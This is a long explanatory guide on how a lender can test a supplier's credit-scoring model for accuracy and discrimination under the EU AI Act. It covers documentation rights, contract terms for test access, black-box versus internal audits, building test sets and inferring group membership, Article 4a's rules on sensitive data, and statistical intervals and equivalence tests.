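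A separate item requires the provider to explain why its metrics suit the system, so a supplier that reported only overall accuracy would have to justify that choice. The provider must also record the changes it planned in advance, the relevant changes it made over the system's life, and its plan for monitoring performance after sale.

Annex IV sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between groups, so a complete file can describe a poor model. Nobody outside the provider has to check the file for a credit-scoring system before sale. According to the preamble to the 2026 regulation, biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess compliance. A CE mark on a credit-scoring system is therefore the provider's own statement that the system complies.

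Smaller companies may supply the required information in simplified form. The original Act allowed this for small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees. The amendment extended it to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750. Both groups must also stay under financial limits. The Commission must provide the form, and notified bodies must accept it. Many suppliers of specialised scoring or recruitment tools are small enough to qualify. A buyer negotiating for a copy of the file should also ask for the underlying test reports, because the simplified form may contain much less detail.

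The provider must keep the file available to national authorities for 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 18*. A provider that is itself a financial institution keeps it with the records that financial services law requires. The provider of a system first sold in 2028 could destroy the file in 2038, even though a 25-year mortgage that a lender granted with the system's help in 2030 would run until 2055. A lender that expects disputes over old decisions should keep its own copies of the documents it obtains.

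The Act gives an ordinary deployer no right to read the technical documentation, although a buyer that becomes a provider under Article 25 can demand what it needs to comply. National bodies that enforce discrimination law can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority (the national authority that enforces the Act) if they need it for their work. In a dispute over refused loans, such a body might therefore have read the supplier's test reports even though the lender has not seen them.

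### What the deployer receives

The instructions for use are the document written for the deployer. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires them to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and to enable deployers to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The Commission's text of *Article 15* requires the provider to declare in the instructions the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used. It does not prescribe a metric, so a supplier could declare only the AUC, without giving error rates at the cut-off the lender uses.

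The provider gives the system's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and its capacity to explain outputs only "where applicable". A provider that considers group figures inappropriate may leave them out of the instructions, even though they belong in the technical documentation. The table compares the two documents and lists the buyer's remaining questions.

| Subject | Technical documentation, kept for authorities | Instructions for use, given to the deployer | What the buyer still has to ask |
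|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and version | Intended purpose, version, and relation to earlier versions | Intended purpose | Which version will we test and use, and when did it first go on sale? |
| Test data | Main characteristics of the validation and testing data | Relevant information about the data, when appropriate | Which people, countries and years do the data cover, and how did you define default? |
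| Accuracy | Expected overall accuracy and the metrics used | Accuracy, its metrics, and circumstances that may affect it | At what cut-off did you measure it, and on how many cases? |
| Groups | Degrees of accuracy for specific groups | Performance for specific groups, when appropriate | What are the four counts for each group? |
| Discrimination | Metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, and foreseeable sources of discrimination | Known or foreseeable risks to fundamental rights | Which gaps did you measure, and what did you change as a result? |
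| Choice of metrics | Why the metrics suit the system | No specific requirement | Why did you choose this metric, and what do the others show? |
| Test reports | Test logs and all reports, dated and signed | No specific requirement | May we read the reports, in confidence if necessary? |
| Changes | Planned changes, and relevant changes over the system's life | Planned changes | How and when will you tell us about unplanned changes? |
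| Inputs | Specifications, as appropriate | Specifications, when appropriate | What does the system do if a field is empty? |
| Explanations | Technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs | The same measures, and the system's capacity to explain outputs, where applicable | Does each score come with reasons, and how do you generate them? |
| Logs | Logs of the provider's own tests | How to collect, store and interpret the system's logs, where relevant | What does each entry contain, and how long do you keep it? |

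The supplier's answers can help the lender avoid a failed test. If the supplier replies that its test data contain only homeowners, the lender knows to include plenty of tenants in its own. If the supplier can't supply the four counts for any group, it has probably never compared error rates between groups. The lender should send its questions in writing and attach the replies to the contract, so that it has a remedy if they prove false.

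### The state of the European standards

A supplier may answer such questions by pointing to a certificate, whose value depends on the standard behind it. Under the AI Act, harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If the Commission cites one in the Official Journal, a system that complies with it has a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission explains that authorities must then prove that the system does not comply. An annex to each cited standard shows which requirements its clauses cover. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not apply them must describe in its technical documentation how it met the requirements.

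The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including data sets, logging, transparency, accuracy and robustness. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced the citation of the first standard, EN 18286:2026, on 19 October 2026. It covers quality management, not any of the five areas named above. The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, does not yet give a presumption of conformity.

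Compliance with EN 18286 is evidence of how a supplier organises its work, such as whether it has procedures for testing its systems and dealing with faults. The lender can't learn from it how often the model is wrong about group B. Some suppliers advertise certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The Commission found that standard's goals and definitions inconsistent with the quality management the Act requires, so it asked for a new one.

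Buyers can also see little of how the remaining standards are being developed. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called on the European Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The access to secure by contract

The buyer has the best chance of negotiating access before it signs the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. The lender needs the clauses below to carry out its planned tests.

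The lender should receive scores as well as decisions. Approvals and refusals are enough to calculate error rates at one cut-off, but the lender needs scores to try another cut-off or to check calibration. Scores also make it easier to detect unequal treatment. Suppose the cut-off is 600 and changing an applicant's sex from male to female lowers the score from 640 to 615. The model approves both versions, so a tester who sees only decisions finds no difference. Yet if the model deducts 25 points from every woman, it refuses all those who would otherwise have scored between 600 and 624. The contract should require unrounded scores, recorded before the supplier applies any additional rules, such as automatic refusal of applicants under 21.

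The supplier should also keep one version of the model fixed throughout the test and return its version number with every score. If it updates the model halfway through, the lender's results will mix scores from two models. The supplier should keep the old version available for some months after any update, so that the lender can run both versions on the same cases and see whose scores have changed.

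For the same reason, the lender needs advance notice of changes. Under the Act, the instructions for use cover only changes that the provider planned when it first assessed the system's conformity. A contract clause might require 60 days' notice of any change to the model, its data sources or its treatment of missing values. The right period depends on how long the lender takes to repeat its tests. If the new version fails them, the clause should let the lender postpone the switch or end the contract. Urgent security repairs need an exception, with notice as soon as possible afterwards.

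Buyers can easily underestimate how many queries testing takes. Scoring 4,000 past borrowers takes 4,000 queries, and testing five altered versions of each application takes another 20,000. At €0.50 per score, the 24,000 queries would cost €12,000, and repeating them after four updates a year would add €48,000 annually. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one round would take 24 days. The lender should agree a separate price and limit for test queries before it signs.

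Test queries can also fail because some scoring services use the applicant's name and address to look up a credit history. Such a service may reject an invented applicant or ignore the feature the tester changed. The supplier then has to offer a test service that accepts complete, altered records and runs the same model as the live one. The test service must not record test queries as real credit applications, since a run of recent applications can lower a person's score with other lenders.

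The lender needs explicit permission to test, because standard terms of service often prohibit automated queries, benchmarking or reverse engineering. Suppliers have some reason for this, since anyone who collects enough pairs of inputs and scores can train a fairly good copy of the model and stop paying for the original. A reasonable compromise is to let the lender build a surrogate model (an imitation used to explain the original or choose queries) only for testing, and not to make decisions or to sell.

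Permission to publish test results is often harder to get. At a minimum, the lender must be able to show its results to regulators, courts and its own auditors, and to use them when explaining a decision to an applicant. A public body may have to publish them. A supplier reasonably worried about errors could have 30 days to comment on a draft, but should not be able to block publication. A lender that accepts a ban on disclosure may be unable to warn anybody if it finds evidence of a fault.

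Another clause should require the supplier to delete the lender's test records when the test ends and forbid it to train or tune its model on them. If the supplier does train on them, a second test on the same records will make the next version look better than it is. The supplier doesn't need to know which group each borrower belongs to, because the lender can match scores to groups afterwards. When an organisation relies on Article 4a of the Act to test for bias, that article forbids it to pass on sensitive data such as ethnic origin.

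Finally, the contract should guarantee access to logs of the live system. Each entry should contain the time, the inputs as the model received them, the model version and the score. The logged inputs make it easy to spot errors that may not be noticeable from the score, such as the lender's software sending monthly income when the model expects annual income.

Public buyers can base these terms on the EU's model contractual clauses for the public procurement of AI, updated in March 2025, which have one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The high-risk version requires the supplier to give the buyer the instructions for use and the technical documentation, which the Act otherwise reserves for authorities. The supplier must also cooperate with audits and help the buyer explain individual decisions. The clauses are voluntary and leave matters such as price and liability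 to the rest of the contract. A private lender can adapt them, although a small customer of a large supplier may have to accept the supplier's own terms.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another regulator issued SR 11-7, guidance on model risk for US banks. It told banks to require vendors to provide evidence of how they had developed a model, test results, and a statement of the model's limitations. Because vendors often withheld code, it advised banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing inputs and observing the output) and on comparison with other models. It also told them to plan for a vendor ending support for its product. The interagency guidance that replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 still treats the validation of vendors' models as important.

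### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that even a generous contract of this kind would not support a proper audit if the model's internals stay closed.

Access to a model's weights can make its failures easier to find. A tester who can only send queries will find a fault only by sending an input that triggers it, and no one can try every input. An application form with 20 yes-or-no fields can be filled in 1,048,576 ways, and 24,000 queries would cover about 2% of them. With the weights, an auditor can often calculate which changes to an input will alter the output most, and search in that direction. If the credit model is a simple scorecard, the auditor can read from the weights that it deducts 40 points for a certain postcode. A tester limited to queries will notice the deduction only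 if the test set contains enough people who live there.

Casper and colleagues also point out that outputs reveal little about a system's separate parts. A supplier might correct a biased model by adding a rule that raises certain scores. The lender would see acceptable results without knowing that they depend on this rule, which could fail when the mix of applicants changes. Black-box results are of limited help in repairing a fault because they show that something is wrong but not what caused it. Casper and colleagues also doubt whether explanations derived from queries alone are reliable.

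"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" describes ways to let auditors examine a model's internals without the supplier publishing it. An auditor could work at the supplier's premises, or run analyses on its computers without being able to copy the weights, and confidentiality agreements could protect trade secrets. The paper also calls for outside-the-box access, meaning access to material such as the supplier's test reports. This is more practical for a buyer, because many lenders employ nobody who could analyse a large model's weights, but their analysts can read a test report.

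The argument is strongest for large neural networks that accept free text or images, where the possible inputs are practically endless and a rare failure may be dangerous. It is weaker for the lender's main question, how often the model refuses good borrowers in each group. That question is about outputs, and Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries help more with such questions than a view of the inner layers. The argument is also weaker for testing for disadvantage under EU indirect discrimination law, because an organisation's decisions can show it without any knowledge of how the model works.

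Another advantage of black-box tests is that the lender can run them on its own applicants. Even an expert with full access to the model's weights cannot tell from them how many of this lender's customers will repay, so access to the internals complements tests on local data but does not replace them.

The two positions conflict less than the paper's title suggests, because they concern different conclusions. If the lender finds a 10-point gap in a sound sample, the gap is real whatever the code looks like, but finding no gap shows only that the model did not produce a large one among those people at that cut-off.

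For an ordinary credit score, the lender should first negotiate for the model's scores, a fixed version of the model, permission to run plenty of queries, and the supplier's test reports. It should ask for an independent expert to inspect the internals if its tests reveal a gap that nobody can explain, or if the model takes in so much varied information that the lender's analysts cannot choose a sensible range of test cases.

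## Building the test set and finding out who belongs to which group

Once the lender has set its targets and signed the contract, it needs a test set of cases on which to run the model. Each case should have a known outcome and, where possible, the person's group. The 4,000 past borrowers are such a set. The calculations so far depend on the assumptions that these borrowers resemble future applicants, that their recorded outcomes are right and that the lender knows everyone's group. In practice, the lender has to work to establish all three.

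### Choosing cases that resemble future applicants

The lender's own files are the best source of test cases because they describe the people who apply to it for loans. Its analysts first write down how the lender will use the model, for example to decide on online applications for unsecured loans of up to €20,000. They then take all the past cases that fit this description, or a random sample of them.

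The test set can only include loans old enough to show whether the borrower defaulted. If the lender defines default as 60 days of missed payments within two years of the loan, a test in January 2027 cannot use loans made after January 2025. Older loans add cases but come from different economic conditions, and those from 2020 and 2021 are a poor guide because pandemic payment holidays hid some defaults. The lender might use loans from 2023 and 2024 and report the results for each year separately, to see whether the error rates are changing.

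Each record must contain only what the lender knew on the day of the application. If the lender's database overwrites an applicant's income with the latest figure, or adds a note about payments missed since then, the model receives later information and looks more accurate than it will be in use. The analysts should also keep awkward cases, such as forms with an empty income field, because the live model will receive those too.

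A sample that matches past applicants may not match future ones. A quarter of the lender's test cases belong to group B. If a marketing campaign is likely to raise that share to 40%, the expected overall accuracy falls from 80.25% to 0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 75% = 79.2%, which misses the target of 80%. The lender can calculate this without new cases if new members of each group resemble the old ones. It can also draw extra cases from a small group to estimate that group's error rates better, then use the same weighting to give the group its proper share in the overall figures.

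Public benchmarks are weaker evidence. The German Credit data, which fairness researchers often use, describe 1,000 loans that a German bank made in the 1970s. They lack fields that a modern credit model needs, and a good result on them would be little evidence of how the model performs on people who apply online today. The supplier's own test sample is more recent and in the right format, but the supplier chose it, and the people in it are other lenders' customers. The lender can still use it to check the connection. If the lender runs the sample and cannot reproduce the supplier's figures, it is probably sending the inputs in the wrong form.

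### Cases from the model's training data

A model can do unusually well on cases from its training data because it has partly memorised their outcomes. Even the lender's private records may overlap with that data, because many lenders report repayments to a credit bureau, a company that collects payment histories, and the supplier may have trained its model on the bureau's data.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 4,000 borrowers were in the training data and that the model classifies 90% of them correctly. Since its overall accuracy is 80.25%, it classifies only 77% of the other 3,000 correctly. If those 3,000 repaid at the same rate as the rest, a rule that approves everyone would classify 77.5% of them correctly. The model would then have met its accuracy target while doing slightly worse than that rule on borrowers who weren't in its training data.

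The lender should therefore ask where the training data came from and what period they cover, and test on loans made after that period. If it has too few of these, it can compare the model's accuracy on earlier and later loans. A drop in accuracy suggests that the model was trained on some of the earlier loans, but it could also mean that the later loans are harder to predict. Running the lender's old scorecard on both sets helps to separate the two explanations, because its accuracy should also fall if the later loans are harder.

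Checking whether test cases were in the training data is harder for general language models. Their developers train them on much of the public web, which includes many published benchmarks and their answers, and rarely list the contents in full. An organisation testing such a model should rely on unpublished cases.

### Applicants the lender refused

A lender knows whether people repaid only if it lent them money. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Employers, for example, face it too, because they learn how well someone does the job only if they hire that person.

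Suppose another 1,000 members of group B applied in the same period and the lender turned them down. The lender can still send their applications to the model, which would approve, say, 300 and refuse 700. These decisions are enough to calculate the selection rate for all group B applicants, which is 900 ÷ 2,000, or 45%, compared with 60% for borrowers alone.

The true positive rate also depends on how many of the 1,000 would have repaid. If the 300 would all have repaid and the 700 would all have defaulted, group B's rate would be 825 ÷ 1,000, or 82.5%. If it were the other way round, the rate would be 525 ÷ 1,400, or 37.5%. The lender can narrow this range by assuming, for example, that between 60% and 80% of the 300 and between 20% and 40% of the 700 would have repaid. The rate would then lie between 61% and 71%, so the 75% that the lender measured among its borrowers would be too high.

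The lender has several ways to deal with the missing outcomes:

| Remedy | What the lender has to assume | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Report results for past borrowers only | Future applicants will go through a similar screening before the model scores them | The assumption is false if the model replaces that screening |
| Lend to a random sample of people it would normally refuse | These loans resemble its ordinary ones | Defaults cost the lender money and leave borrowers in debt |
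| Obtain bureau records of how refused applicants repaid other lenders | The other loans are comparable | People who found no loan anywhere remain unknown |
| Give more weight to borrowers who resemble refused applicants | Approved and refused people with the same recorded details repay equally often | Loan officers may have refused people for reasons that are not in the file |
| Use the cases of the most lenient loan officers | Applications reached officers at random | Even lenient officers refuse some people |
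| Calculate best and worst cases | Nothing, or stated limits on repayment rates | The range may be too wide to decide anything |

Only random lending produces the missing outcomes directly. If the lender approved 100 of the 1,000 at random, each would represent ten applicants. If 60 defaulted at a cost of €5,000 each, the lender would lose €300,000, less the profit on the other 40 loans. EU consumer credit law also allows a loan only if the lender's assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. At most, a lender could approve people at random just below its old cut-off, which would reveal nothing about applicants further down.

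Giving more weight to similar borrowers takes little work, and credit analysts often do it, calling it "reject inference". But it assumes that refused applicants carry the same risk as approved borrowers with identical forms, which the lender cannot test with its own data. If loan officers turned down applicants who seemed evasive in interviews, the refused applicants were probably worse risks. For most lenders, the practical choice is to obtain bureau records and calculate best and worst cases for the people those records do not cover.

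### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

A test can also mislead when the recorded outcome differs from what the organisation wants to know. The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra-care programmes. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared its risk scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

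The algorithm predicted each patient's cost, which the hospital used to measure how much care the patient needed. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) explains that white patients have better access to care and seek treatment more often, so they cost more than equally sick Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

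A hospital that tested the algorithm's accuracy against recorded costs, group by group, would have missed this problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) points out that the evidence came from one algorithm at one medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. That caution is fair for the exact figures, but the manufacturer found the same pattern in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the algorithm to predict a combination of cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients with a given score fell by 84%.

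The lender's records of default could have a similar fault. Suppose its staff routinely offer payment plans to customers in group A who fall behind, but seldom to those in group B, and that 60 of group B's 300 recorded defaulters would have repaid with such a plan. If the model approves 15 of these 60, in line with its rate for all of group B's defaulters, then counting the 60 as repayers makes group B's true positive rate 540 ÷ 760, or 71%, and widens the gap between the groups from 10 points to 14.

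The lender can check for this kind of fault by repeating the test with several definitions of the outcome, such as 60 days late, 90 days late and money finally lost. If the gap between the groups changes a lot from one definition to another, the lender needs to find out why before relying on any of them. A small sample may be enough for a first check. The 2025 study used 1,024 patients, with equal numbers from each race, to compare total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible outcomes. Its method identified the outcome that produced the least bias.

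The lender should also be wary of a supplier that presents a long list of inputs as an advantage. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that an extra input can make a model worse at predicting the outcome that matters, even while making it better at predicting a flawed substitute for that outcome.

### Ways to learn someone's group

The lender already has its applicants' sex and date of birth, because it checks their identity documents. It is much less likely to know their ethnic origin or religion, and the most reliable way to find out is to ask. It can send a voluntary questionnaire after the loan decision and keep the replies away from its loan officers, so that applicants need not fear their answers will count against them.

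Many borrowers will not return the questionnaire, and those who do may differ from the rest. The lender can partly check for this because it has a score for everyone. The model approves 70.5% of the 4,000 borrowers. If it approves 85% of those who responded, the respondents are not representative, and the lender should weight their answers or treat the result with caution.

Linking records avoids the problem of non-response. Another department of the organisation or a public register may record people's group membership. But data protection law restricts the use of personal data for a new purpose, and records collected for another reason may be out of date or use different categories.

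A trusted third party, such as a statistical office that already holds data on ethnic origin, can link borrowers to groups without telling the lender which group anyone belongs to. The lender sends the office each borrower's identity, outcome and model output. The office matches these to its own records and returns only totals, for example that the model approved 525 of group B's 700 good borrowers. It has to withhold very small totals, because a category with one person in it would reveal that person's group. The lender also depends on the office for any further analysis, and in many countries no suitable body offers the service.

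If none of these works, the lender can infer group membership from names and addresses. The usual method in US fair-lending work is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), because US law generally bars lenders from asking about race except on mortgage applications. BISG combines two sets of census figures. For one borrower, the steps might be:

1. Look up the surname. Of the people who have it, 70% belong to group B and 30% to group A.
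2. Look up the neighbourhood. It is home to 0.2% of all members of group B in the country and 0.6% of all members of group A.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group. This gives 0.70 × 0.002 = 0.0014 for B and 0.30 × 0.006 = 0.0018 for A.
4. Divide each result by their sum, 0.0032. The borrower has a 44% chance of belonging to group B and a 56% chance of belonging to group A.

Based on surname alone, the borrower was more likely to be in group B, but adding the address made group A more likely. The analyst can put each person in the most likely group, keep only people whose probability exceeds a threshold such as 80%, or count this borrower as 0.44 of a person in group B. A threshold reduces errors, but it excludes people with common names and those in mixed neighbourhoods.

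The calculation assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to neighbourhood. It also needs a table of group membership by surname, which many European countries do not publish. Inferring someone's group does not avoid the rules on sensitive data either. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled that data which indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation count as sensitive, and the same reasoning probably applies to guessing ethnic origin from a name.

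### How wrong group labels change the gap

Errors in inferred labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose that 80% of the people whom the lender labels B truly belong to B, and that 5% of those it labels A also belong to B. The true selection rates are 74% for group A and 60% for group B, a gap of 14 points. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the lender will find:

- People labelled B: 0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 74% = 62.8%
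- People labelled A: 0.95 × 74% + 0.05 × 60% = 73.3%

The measured gap is 10.5 points. The impact ratio rises from 0.81 to 0.86, so a model that failed the 0.80 target by a little could appear to pass it. The general rule is:

- Measured gap = true gap × (share of those labelled B who are B − share of those labelled A who are B)

Here the term in brackets is 0.80 − 0.05, or 0.75. A lender that knows these two shares can divide 10.5 by 0.75 to recover the true gap of 14 points.

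This correction fails if the errors are related to approval, which is quite likely when the labels depend on addresses. Members of group B who live in mostly group A neighbourhoods may be richer than other members of group B, and the method will tend to mislabel them as A. Members of group A whom it mislabels as B may live in poorer areas. In an example where the true gap is 14 points, if the model approves 80% of the mislabelled members of B and 60% of the mislabelled members of A, the measured gap is about 18 points and the correction raises it to 24. If the true gap is the same but the model approves 40% of the mislabelled members of B and 80% of the mislabelled members of A, the measured gap is 5 points and the correction raises it to 7.

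The lender can check whether the simple correction is safe by asking a few hundred people for their group and comparing their answers with the inferred labels. It should do this separately for people the model approves and people it refuses. If the inferred labels are wrong more often in one set than in the other, the simple correction is unsafe.

### What Article 4a of the AI Act allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of sensitive data unless an exception applies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these categories cover information about a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religion or philosophy, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone.

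Sex and age are protected attributes in discrimination law but are not on this list, so the lender can compare men with women, or younger with older applicants, under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Those rules require a legal basis and a clear purpose. Nationality and country of birth are not listed either, but a lender that uses them as a stand-in for ethnic origin should treat them as sensitive.

Article 4a provides an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, the date that *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives for the amendments as a whole. The original Act offered this exception only to providers of high-risk systems. The new article extends it to deployers and to other AI systems because, according to the preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union, a deployer's actions can also cause bias.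 The lender can use the exception in early 2027, although most rules for high-risk credit systems do not start until that December.

A deployer may process sensitive data only in exceptional cases, and only as far as strictly necessary to deal with bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The article particularly emphasises systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. Credit scoring is an example, because the people a lender refuses today will be missing from the repayment records that train its next model.

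Six further conditions apply:

| Condition in Article 4a | What the lender would do |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | Consider the alternatives first, including anonymous totals from a third party |
| Technical limits on re-use, and strong security such as pseudonymisation | Replace names with case numbers and keep the group labels out of its marketing and lending systems |
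| Strict, documented control of access | Name the few analysts who may see the labels and log each use |
| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | Match groups to scores on its own computers |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date and keep only the totals for each group |
| A written record of why the processing was strictly necessary | Add the reasons to its GDPR records before the test starts |

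Synthetic data (invented records) cannot replace real borrowers' records in every test. Artificial pairs of applications can show whether changing a feature changes the model's output, but not how often this lender refuses creditworthy applicants in group B. The lender could use that argument to meet the first condition.

Because other parties may not access the group labels, the lender has to run the test without sending them to the supplier. It gives each borrower a random case number and sends the supplier that number with the ordinary inputs the model needs. The supplier returns a score for each number. The lender then attaches the group labels in-house and calculates the rates. It can give the supplier aggregate results, such as a true positive rate of 75% for group B, but not the file used to calculate them.

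The lender could accidentally reveal the labels by sending all of group B in one batch and telling the supplier so, or by uploading the combined file to a supplier's online fairness tool. Article 4a does not define "other parties", so it is unclear whether the ban covers a contractor that handles data only on the lender's instructions. Until an authority or a court settles this, it is safer for the lender's own staff to do the matching.

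The deletion rule is awkward for a lender that has to test again after each update to the model, because once the bias is corrected, the lender must delete the labels and then collect them again for the next test. Before deleting the labels, it should save the counts of true and false positives and negatives for each group, which are enough to defend its results later.

Article 4a permits deployers to test for bias but expressly does not require it. A lender that does not collect data on ethnicity does not breach the article, though it may then struggle to answer a claim of indirect discrimination.

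### How the data protection authorities changed the text

The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 was looser. *Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported the wider exception in principle. It was issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Both bodies accepted that undetected bias can do more harm than the processing needed to find it, and that a list of high-risk systems can never be complete. But they wanted tighter limits to prevent abuse.

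The authorities' clearest success was on the test of necessity. The original Act required processing to be "strictly necessary". The draft required it to be "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. The authorities asked for "strictly necessary" throughout. CMS's *The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that Parliament and the member states restored that wording in their provisional agreement of May 2026. The final article uses it for both providers and deployers.

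The authorities also objected that the draft did not make clear whether organisations outside the high-risk rules were required to look for bias or only permitted to. The final text rules out any obligation. It also specifies the kinds of bias that justify the processing, as the authorities had asked, and the preamble gives a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences as an example of a system outside the high-risk category.

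EDPB and EDPS (2026) also recommended that, for systems that are not high-risk, the use of sensitive data be allowed only where the risk of harm from bias is "sufficiently serious". The final article adopts only part of this recommendation. It refers to bias "likely" to have a negative impact on fundamental rights, but sets no separate threshold for how serious that impact must be. An organisation that tests a minor system has to decide for itself how serious is serious enough.

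The authorities also stressed that they would be the first to supervise any processing under Article 4a. The article does not mention them, but the amended Act keeps data protection law in force for personal data, so a lender that mishandles group labels still answers to its national data protection authority. The EDPB and the Commission are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act apply together, and these will cover bias detection. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026), the two bodies could adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

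## Measuring accuracy and group gaps, and how many cases it takes

The lender can run the model on 4,000 past borrowers whose outcomes and groups it knows, and count the errors. A different 4,000 borrowers would have produced slightly different counts, so the lender has to work out how much a result could vary by chance before comparing it with the target.

### From outputs to confidence intervals

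The test takes five steps:

1. Send each application to the model under its case number, and record the score, the time and the model version.
2. Match the scores to the borrowers' outcomes and groups, and check that each of the 4,000 cases appears exactly once.
3. Apply the planned cut-off and count the true and false positives and negatives in each group.
4. Calculate each measure with a 95% confidence interval.
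5. Compare the whole interval with the target.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend sending all the queries within a short period, in case the model changes.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. Its width depends on the standard error, which measures how much a result varies from one sample to the next. Suppose that group A has a rate *a*, based on *m* people, and group B has a rate *b*, based on *n* people. The standard errors are:

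- Single rate, such as accuracy: √(*a*(1 − *a*) ÷ *m*)
- Gap between two rates: √(*a*(1 − *a*) ÷ *m* + *b*(1 − *b*) ÷ *n*)
- Natural logarithm of the impact ratio: √((1 − *a*) ÷ (*a* × *m*) + (1 − *b*) ÷ (*b* × *n*))

The 95% interval is the result plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of interval works for the selection-rate gap in large samples, and shows that the same method applies to the impact ratio and the gap in true positive rates.

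Only people who repaid count towards the true positive rate, so *m* is 2,400 and *n* is 700. The standard error of the gap is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 2,400 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 700), or 1.8 percentage points, and the interval is 10 ± 3.5 points. The lender calculates the interval for the impact ratio using logarithms. The logarithm of 0.81 is −0.210, with an interval of −0.265 to −0.155, which converts back to a ratio of 0.77 to 0.86.

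| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Target | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 80.25% | 79.0% to 81.5% | At least 80% | Undecided |
| Impact ratio | 0.81 | 0.77 to 0.86 | At least 0.80 | Undecided |
| Gap in true positive rates | 10 points | 6.5 to 13.5 points | At most 5 points | Fails |
| Gap in false positive rates | 5 points | −1.1 to 11.1 points | None | Reported only |

The model's measured accuracy and impact ratio met their targets, but both intervals extend below the required values, so the lender can't tell whether the model really meets them. The model clearly fails on true positive rates, because even the lowest plausible gap is above five points.

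Some measures, such as the AUC gap, have no simple formula for the standard error, so the lender can use the bootstrap instead. A computer draws 4,000 borrowers at random from the test set, allowing the same person to come up more than once, and recalculates the measure. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval. If some people took out several loans, the computer should draw people, not loans. One person's loans tend to turn out alike, so drawing them separately would make the interval too narrow.

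A lender that sets interest rates with the model may want to compare people from different groups who have similar incomes and debts. Analysts usually do this with a regression, a formula that estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Huang and Hooker show that the standard errors most software reports by default are wrong here, because they assume random noise in the prices, whereas a pricing model normally gives the same person the same price every time. In data on 34 car insurers in Illinois, the correct standard errors differed from the default ones by a factor of up to 2.6, in either direction. Most statistical software has an option called "robust" standard errors that corrects this.

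None of these intervals accounts for wrong group labels, badly recorded defaults or the missing outcomes of refused applicants. These problems can shift a result by more than the full width of its interval, and a larger sample does not reduce them.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show fairness

The false positive rates differ by five points, with an interval from −1.1 to 11.1. Since the interval includes zero, a supplier could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference between the groups", but it also includes a gap of 11 points. The test has too few defaulters, 600 in group A and 300 in group B, to rule out either no gap or an 11-point gap.

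A significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that there is no gap. A supplier that tests very few people will therefore almost always "pass". In a very large sample, the same test flags harmless differences. With a hundred times as many borrowers, the lender would find a gap of 0.4 points in true positive rates statistically significant, although its tolerance is five points.

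Huang and Hooker propose an equivalence test instead, which drug regulators use to check that a generic medicine works like the original. The analyst starts by assuming that the gap is too large, and the model passes only if the data show otherwise. For a five-point tolerance, two tests must both succeed, one showing that the gap is above −5 and the other that it is below +5. With a 5% risk of error, this is the same as requiring the 90% interval to lie entirely between −5 and +5. Using the lender's 95% interval makes the test slightly stricter.

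For an impact ratio, the matching range is 0.80 to 1.25, because either group could have the lower rate. The lender's 90% interval, 0.77 to 0.85, extends below 0.80, so the model would still not pass with the narrower interval.

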